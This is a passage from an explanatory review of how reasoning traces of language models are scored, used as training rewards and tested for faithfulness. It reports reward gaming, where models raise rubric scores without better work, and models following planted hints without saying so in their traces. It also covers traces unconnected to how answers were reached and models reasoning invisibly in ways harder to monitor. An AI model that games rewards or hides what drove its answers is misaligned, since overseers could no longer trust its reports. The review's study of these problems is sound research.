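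Changing the reasoning and observing the answers can show more than a correlation. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* reports that two models' accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points when they were told to make every step relevant and coherent. Each test has only 30 questions, so the gain is about a third of a question per run.

The paper's more detailed results suggest that the measured qualities don't always rise and fall with accuracy. On the 2024 test, coherence, relevance and accuracy all rose for both models. On the 2025 test, the share of fully coherent solutions from a DeepSeek model rose from 66.7% to 76.7% while its accuracy stayed at 60.0%. The other model, QwQ-32B, improved in accuracy from 70.0% to 76.7% while its coherence fell from 90.0% to 86.7%.

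Choosing training examples by these qualities had a larger effect. The researchers took a pool of about 159,000 solutions and selected 1,000 in which every step was relevant and coherent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them reached 36.7% accuracy on competition maths, compared with 30.0% after training on 1,000 solutions that others had chosen for difficulty, diversity and general quality.

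Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, took a similar approach in physics. They scored traces on how well each trace's content and order matched a reference list of reasoning steps, and on whether it kept making progress, then trained models on the higher-scoring half. They report that both the reasoning and the answers improved. Because the score rewards matching content as well as order, either could explain the better answers.

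### Rubric scores as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can add the rubric score to the reward and see whether answers improve. Xie and colleagues did this with their problem-specific maths rubrics, which GPT-5 wrote after comparing correct and flawed solutions.

In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric rewards the multiplication, the expansion and the final subtraction, and penalises forgetting the 2. It also gives a bonus for reaching the answer without solving for x or y.

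The training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, each with numbered steps.
2. The judge grades each solution and links each rubric item to a step.
3. A program adds up the rewards and penalties for each step and compares the total with those for the same step number in the other solutions.
4. The program combines this comparison with a separate one based mainly on the final answer.

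For solution i and a token in step k, the learning signal is:

signal = (r_i − μ) / σ + (d_ik − μ_k) / σ_k

r_i is the reward for the answer and format, and d_ik is the rubric total for the step. Each μ is a mean and each σ is a standard deviation, both taken across the solutions being compared. A good step can therefore earn credit even if the solution's answer is wrong.

The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests:

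| Training reward | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only (DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score for the whole solution (RaR) | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Final answer plus rubric scores for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Rewarding the final answer alone accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with that, adding a single rubric score gains 1.7 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one, while adding step-by-step scores gains 5.3 and 3.5 points. Both rubric methods used the same rubrics and judge, so the extra gain from step-by-step scores probably comes from directing the reward to particular steps.

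These rubrics check mathematical content, so the results don't show that rewarding tidy hierarchies or similar-sized steps would help. The paper also found that correct solutions satisfied 74.2% of the recommended steps and incorrect ones 24.7%. Some of that difference follows from the wording of the rubrics, since one item in the example requires the solution to state the correct answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuCL*, used general criteria, which makes their study closer to the Thinker rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about images. Four easier criteria cover matters such as whether the model identified the relevant objects. Two harder ones cover step coherence and whether the visual evidence supports each inference. The reward is:

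r = 0.7 r_answer + 0.3[(1 − λ) r_easy + λ r_hard]

The weight λ starts at zero. It rises only after the model's average score on the easier criteria has stayed at 0.9 or higher for 20 training steps.

Average accuracy on seven tests was 52.2% before training and 57.1% after training on final answers alone. Adding the six criteria with equal weights raised it to only 57.6%, while the gradual schedule raised it to 60.1%. Nearly half of the schedule's advantage over final answers alone came from a single object-counting test. Chen and colleagues didn't test the coherence criterion separately, so its contribution is unknown.

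The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. When the weight on the final answer rose from 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on the WeMath test fell from 71.5% to 53.8%, below the 58.5% the model scored before training. If single training runs vary this much, the half-point gain from equal weights could easily be due to chance.

Kim and Yang used their structural score, TRACE, as a reward in training a small DeepSeek model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.8% before training, 77.9% after training on accuracy and length, and 84.7% when they added TRACE. On ARC-Challenge, which they didn't use for training, accuracy was 55.8%, 57.9% and 59.9%. The comparison controls for length but not for the extra feedback TRACE provides. The training method learns from differences among four attempts at a question, so when all four are right or all four are wrong, accuracy gives it nothing to learn from, but TRACE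 still does. Another reward with finely graded scores might also have helped.

### Higher scores without better work

The same experiments produced clear cases of gaming, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. When Kim and Yang rewarded TRACE alone, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When they added a reward for length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning irrelevant to the facts. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced both problems. Kim and Yang describe these as preliminary observations and don't report how often the problems occurred.

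Xie and colleagues also blame gaming for the fact that models trained on a single rubric score often revised and rechecked their work without finishing. They classified 48.1% of these models' responses on the 2025 AIME as looping, compared with 26.5% for their own method. But the rate for the untrained model was higher, at 56.8%.

The number of self-correction phrases gives their explanation more support. Responses averaged 0.9 of these phrases before training, 25.4 after training on the single rubric score and 14.8 after training on step scores. The comparison leaves out the model trained on final answers alone, so it doesn't establish that the rubric caused the increase.

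A model trained on the four Thinker questions could avoid difficult searches by asking only for facts that are easy to find, such as the release year of each film. The plan would be orderly, the steps would be similar in size and the passages would answer them, but the model would still have to guess which director died first. A judge scoring hierarchy strictly might object that the plan doesn't answer the question, but the other three scores would be perfect. Rewarding correct answers would discourage this shortcut only when the guess was wrong.

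### What coherence is worth when accuracy stays the same

A coherent trace can still be useful if it helps people find mistakes. Suppose a system answers a share a of questions correctly, and a person who reads its traces catches a share d of the wrong answers. The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the reader is:

U = (1 − a)(1 − d)

Thinker and ReSearch both had an exact match score of about 0.42 on HotpotQA, so about 58 of every 100 answers counted as wrong. If readers caught 40% of the wrong answers, they would miss about 35. If a clearer trace helped them catch 60%, they would miss about 23. Without the clearer trace, accuracy would have to rise from 42% to about 61% for readers to miss that few.

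The effect could also go the other way, because an orderly trace may make readers less suspicious. If readers caught only 30% of the wrong answers, they would miss 41.

An example from Kim and Yang illustrates both possibilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to decide whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. It correctly chose "weaker" but then stated that protons generally speed up oxygen's reactions, and wrongly chose "faster". The trace scored 0.86. A chemist could find the mistake quickly because the false premise is in a separate sentence. Someone who didn't know the chemistry would see a well-organised argument in which the model double-checked its work, although it rechecked only the part it already had right.

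A low score can also be misleading. In another example, GPT-OSS-20B correctly diagnosed schizophreniform disorder in a young man with six weeks of symptoms, but its trace scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the low score to the model's hesitation and the correct answer to recall. But in the trace, the model rules out schizophrenia because the symptoms haven't lasted six months, and brief reactive psychosis because the case mentions no source of stress. A doctor checking the diagnosis would probably want to read both reasons.

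Some evidence suggests that clearly marked steps help a program assign credit and blame. When Xie and colleagues removed the instruction to write numbered steps, average accuracy after training fell from 72.5% to 67.9%, close to the result for final answers alone. Their method needs the step boundaries to direct its rewards.

The evidence for human readers is much weaker. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, five of the six annotators said that judging relevance and coherence separately from correctness gave meaningful insight, and the sixth was neutral. These were opinions given just after the task, and the study didn't measure whether the labels helped anyone find more errors or work faster.

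## Whether the trace shows how the answer was reached

To get from a high coherence score to the conclusion that a model reasoned well, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The judge read the trace correctly.
2. The trace is well organised.
3. Its steps are true and valid.
4. It reflects the process that produced the answer.

The four questions in the Thinker rubric directly address only how the reasoning is organised. The question about answerability comes closest to checking truth, but it concerns only what the passages contain.

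A trace can be orderly even if its first step is false. Suppose a model follows the five-step film plan and retrieves a passage that names Frank McDonald as the director of *Hit Parade of 1947*, but records the name John H. Auer. It then finds Auer's date of death, identifies Neeraj Vora as the director of *Khiladi 420*, finds his date of death and compares the two dates. A judge could still give the trace full marks on all four questions. The trace may also be faithful, if the model confused the two directors and relied on every step it wrote. In the earlier example, by contrast, the comparison was flawless but the model wrote it to justify a guess.

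If the judge read the trace correctly, a high score already implies good organisation, so three probabilities remain:

P(good reasoning | high score) = P(J) × P(V | J) × P(F | J, V)

For traces with a high score, J means the judge read the trace correctly, V means its steps are true and valid, and F means it is faithful. Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 gives 0.44, so fewer than half of the high-scoring traces would record good reasoning. The rubric supplies none of these values. A correct answer doesn't establish V either. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level maths problems.

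### Three tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't simply look up the process behind an answer, so they usually change something and see how the model responds.

One test is to cut the trace short after the first step or two and have the model answer at once. If it gives the same answer after sub-problem 1 as after sub-problem 5, the later steps probably had little effect on the answer. The test works poorly for the film question, because a blind guess between two films will match the final answer half the time.

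They can also corrupt a step and let the model continue, as in the earlier example of changing McDonald's death from 1980 to 2019. Nwadike and colleagues turn such edits into a score, the intervention faithfulness rate:

IFR = (1/N) Σ_j (1/|I_j|) Σ_i f_ij

N is the number of questions, I_j is the set of edits to the trace for question j, and f_ij is 1 if edit i changes the answer as expected and 0 otherwise. In the film trace, moving McDonald's death to 2019 or Vora's to 1970 should each switch the answer to *Khiladi 420*. If only one does, the trace contributes 0.5. Search traces complicate this test because the original passage is still in the model's input. A model that notices the edit conflicts with the passage and restores 1980 would lose points, even though it read carefully.

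In the remaining test, the researcher asks a question twice, once normally and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is *Khiladi 420*". If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint in its trace, the trace is missing something that affected the result.

### The 2023 decomposition study

An early study applied all three tests to reasoning made of sub-problems. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They gave it 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, including yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. The model had no search engine and reasoned in three formats:

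- In chain of thought, it reasoned freely, step by step.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text.
- In factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without access to the original question. It then received all the sub-answers and answered the original question.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
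|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a corrupted step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Both decomposed formats made the answer depend more on the written steps, at least when a step was corrupt. But a model that wrote its sub-questions in one text was more easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion than either a model that reasoned freely or one that saw worked examples and answered without reasoning, whose accuracy fell by 16.6 points. In the traces that Radhakrishnan and colleagues inspected, the model never mentioned the suggestion.

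The separate contexts therefore seem to matter more than the layout. A model given only the question of when a band formed can't adjust its answer to fit the user's suggestion.

A judge reading the finished trace may be unable to detect this difference. For the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the printed samples of both decomposed formats contain the same two sub-questions and the same two dates, 1996 and 2004. The Thinker rubric would give these samples the same score, although one format lost 29.1 points of accuracy when the prompt included the user's suggestion and the other lost 9.2. Whether Thinker benefits from separate contexts depends on how much of the original question remains in the model's input when it answers a sub-problem.

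The corruption test also scores a model as more faithful if it carries a planted mistake through to its answer than if it catches the mistake. Some of the jump from 9.6% to 28.7% could therefore have come from the sub-question format making the model worse at repairing errors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct record of the model's reasoning to check their measures against. They also tested only one model, which is now old.

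### Planted hints in newer models

Later studies gave planted hints to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. In one, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

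Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third said it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the option it pointed to. The score is:

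acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Among 10,276 influenced answers, the overall rate was 69.7%. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, and compared it with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models:

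| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |
| All 12 models | 69.7 | 82.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other. The keyword rules accept any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor, includes a plan to work the problem out independently and then uses the professor's answer could meet the first standard but not the second. The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, and half of OLMo-3-7B-Think's traces exceeded 3,800 tokens. It could easily have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

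DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8% of the answers they influenced, almost twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could all have contributed, so the two figures don't show that the model became more honest. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the influenced answers came with no acknowledgement.

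Which text the judge receives also matters. Many reasoning models produce a long private draft and then a shorter visible answer. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, the draft contained such words and the visible answer didn't. In 11.8%, neither contained them. A grader who scores only a summary of the reasoning would miss most of what the draft reveals.

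Nwadike and colleagues cite an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests are too strict because they treat an incomplete account as one that isn't causal. A trace can omit an influence and still contain the steps that led to the answer. Suppose a user suggests *Khiladi 420*, and the model therefore looks harder for evidence that McDonald died late. It finds another Frank McDonald who died in 2019, mistakes him for the director and answers *Khiladi 420*. The comparison in the trace did produce the answer. An auditor could find the error from the trace alone, but would not learn that the user's suggestion led the model to trust the wrong passage.

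### Traces that belong to another problem

A more basic doubt is whether the content of a trace has to matter at all. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell it examined, with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program could therefore check every line of the traces the models wrote.

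The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but gave each maze a trace from a different one. The table shows results on new mazes of the type used in training:

| Training data | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | – |
| Paths with their own traces | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Paths with traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 0 |

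Mismatched traces helped as much as correct ones. For a second pair of models, trained on more open, cave-like mazes, they helped much more, with 89.1% of paths correct compared with 56.2% for correct traces. The models with mismatched traces were solving the maze they were given while writing about another one, so the stated content of the trace can't have been how they solved it.

A judge who compared such a trace with its maze would see the mismatch immediately. Models trained on correct traces also produce invalid traces, but these are harder to spot. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues tested one such model on mazes harder than any in its training set. It solved only 16.2% of the hardest group, and 51.8% of its correct paths in that group had a valid trace.

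Reinforcement learning could widen the gap between correct answers and valid traces. For the cave-like mazes, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among its correct paths fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other type of maze, validity stayed at about 98%. So the decline isn't inevitable, but it is a reason to test Xu and colleagues' claim that further training on answers and format preserved Thinker's logical consistency.

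These results don't transfer directly to large language models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on maths traces made of steps from other problems did worse than it did without that training. Li and colleagues mixed steps from different sources, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues moved whole traces, so the mismatched maze traces were at least consistent in form. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from further training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but warn that its unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

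A companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), is closer to search. It trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to answer questions from a supplied text. Each training trace had two steps that a program could check, one classifying the question and the other picking out the relevant fact. Some models learned from correct traces and others from wrong traces paired with correct answers.

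One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A Llama model trained on wrong traces cited an unrelated job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as evidence, but still correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". Across the study, correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. The abstract doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all the problems or only of those with correct traces. If it is a share of all the problems, errors in the traces would account for part of the shortfall.

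Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people, in four groups of 25, to rate different kinds of traces. Larger models learned best from DeepSeek-R1's long traces, which people found hardest to interpret. The two-step traces were much easier to follow but produced less accurate models. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get training traces that more people can read and audit.

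In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

### Searches as observed behaviour

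Search traces have an advantage over the maths and multiple-choice traces in most of these studies, because a program logs each query and puts the results into the model's input. A grader can therefore check the order of the searches without relying on the model's account. If a model writes that it confirmed McDonald's death in two separate searches and the log contains only one, the claim is false. Nwadike and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which a grader replays the logged calls and compares the results with what the model wrote.

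The log is evidence of more than order. If a query contains McDonald's name, the model had the name when it wrote the query. A passage can also steer later searches, as in the Hawaii example.

The reply is strongest for the rubric's questions about order and answerability, which are graded largely from logged searches and passages. In Thinker, though, the surrounding program sets the order of the sub-problems, so the log partly records what the program did. Grades for hierarchy and granularity depend more on the written plan.

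What happens between searches is less certain:

| Part of the film trace | What the log establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The query about McDonald's death | The model sent it after receiving his name | Why the model chose that query |
| The passage giving 1980 | It was in the model's input | Whether the model used it |
| "McDonald died in 1980" | The model wrote this after the search | Whether the date came from the passage or from memory |
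| "McDonald died first" | The model wrote this before its answer | Whether the comparison decided the answer |

A model could choose *Hit Parade of 1947* at the start, run four searches to support that choice, and leave the same log as a model that chose it only after reading the results. Researchers can test whether the model used the facts in the passages by changing those facts, as Abbas and colleagues did. They could find out when the model chose its answer by stopping it after each search and asking for an answer immediately.

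Suppose that, over many comparison questions, the model gives its final answer 95% of the time before the searches return either date. Guessing between two options would match the final answer about 50% of the time, so the searches probably changed few answers. The model might have remembered the dates or used some shortcut, and the test wouldn't show which. Using invented people and films, and invented passages to match, would at least rule out memory.

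### Validity as evidence of reasoning ability

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful but don't think this disqualifies them as evidence. They want researchers to measure and improve faithfulness. For claims about reasoning ability, they give most weight to validity, which they define more broadly than Lee and Hockenmaier do. Under their definition, each step must be correct by the rules of its subject, and the steps must be consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

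They distinguish this from plausibility, which depends on whether a reader finds the steps convincing. The trace about Auer is plausible to anyone who doesn't know who directed the film, but a program that compared the recorded name with the passage could flag it. Where possible, they prefer checks like this, such as verifying arithmetic, testing constraints or replaying searches, to someone's impression that the steps look right.

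They also sort evidence into levels. At the lowest, researchers report only whether answers are correct. At the next, they publish traces without testing them. At the highest, they check each step and report two figures:

SVR = (1/N) Σ_j (1/T_j) Σ_t v_jt

VSR = (1/N) Σ_j Π_t v_jt

N is the number of traces, T_j is the number of steps in trace j, and v_jt is 1 if step t passes and 0 if it fails. The step validity rate (SVR) is the share of steps that pass, averaged over traces. The verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of traces in which every step passes. If the checker rejects the step that names Auer and accepts the other four, the trace has an SVR of 0.8 and a VSR of 0.

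Nwadike and colleagues also allow a language model with a written rubric as the checker, but the model must judge whether each step is correct. None of the four Thinker questions requires that, so the traces behind Thinker's overall score of 0.904 are unverified by Nwadike and colleagues' definitions.

Their emphasis on validity is reasonable for claims about what a model can do. A model that guesses the right film and then writes a sound argument for it has still produced a sound argument, and a reader can check it without knowing where the guess came from. But validity is not enough to predict the model's behaviour. If the guess drives the answer, the model may choose the older film again when the evidence favours the newer one, and write an equally orderly case for it.

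Mechanical checks would cover only part of a search trace. A program can confirm that the retrieved passage contains "1980", but deciding whether the passage is about the right Frank McDonald may still require a judge. A model can also reproduce a valid solution from its training data, so Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a way to generate new problems of the same kind.
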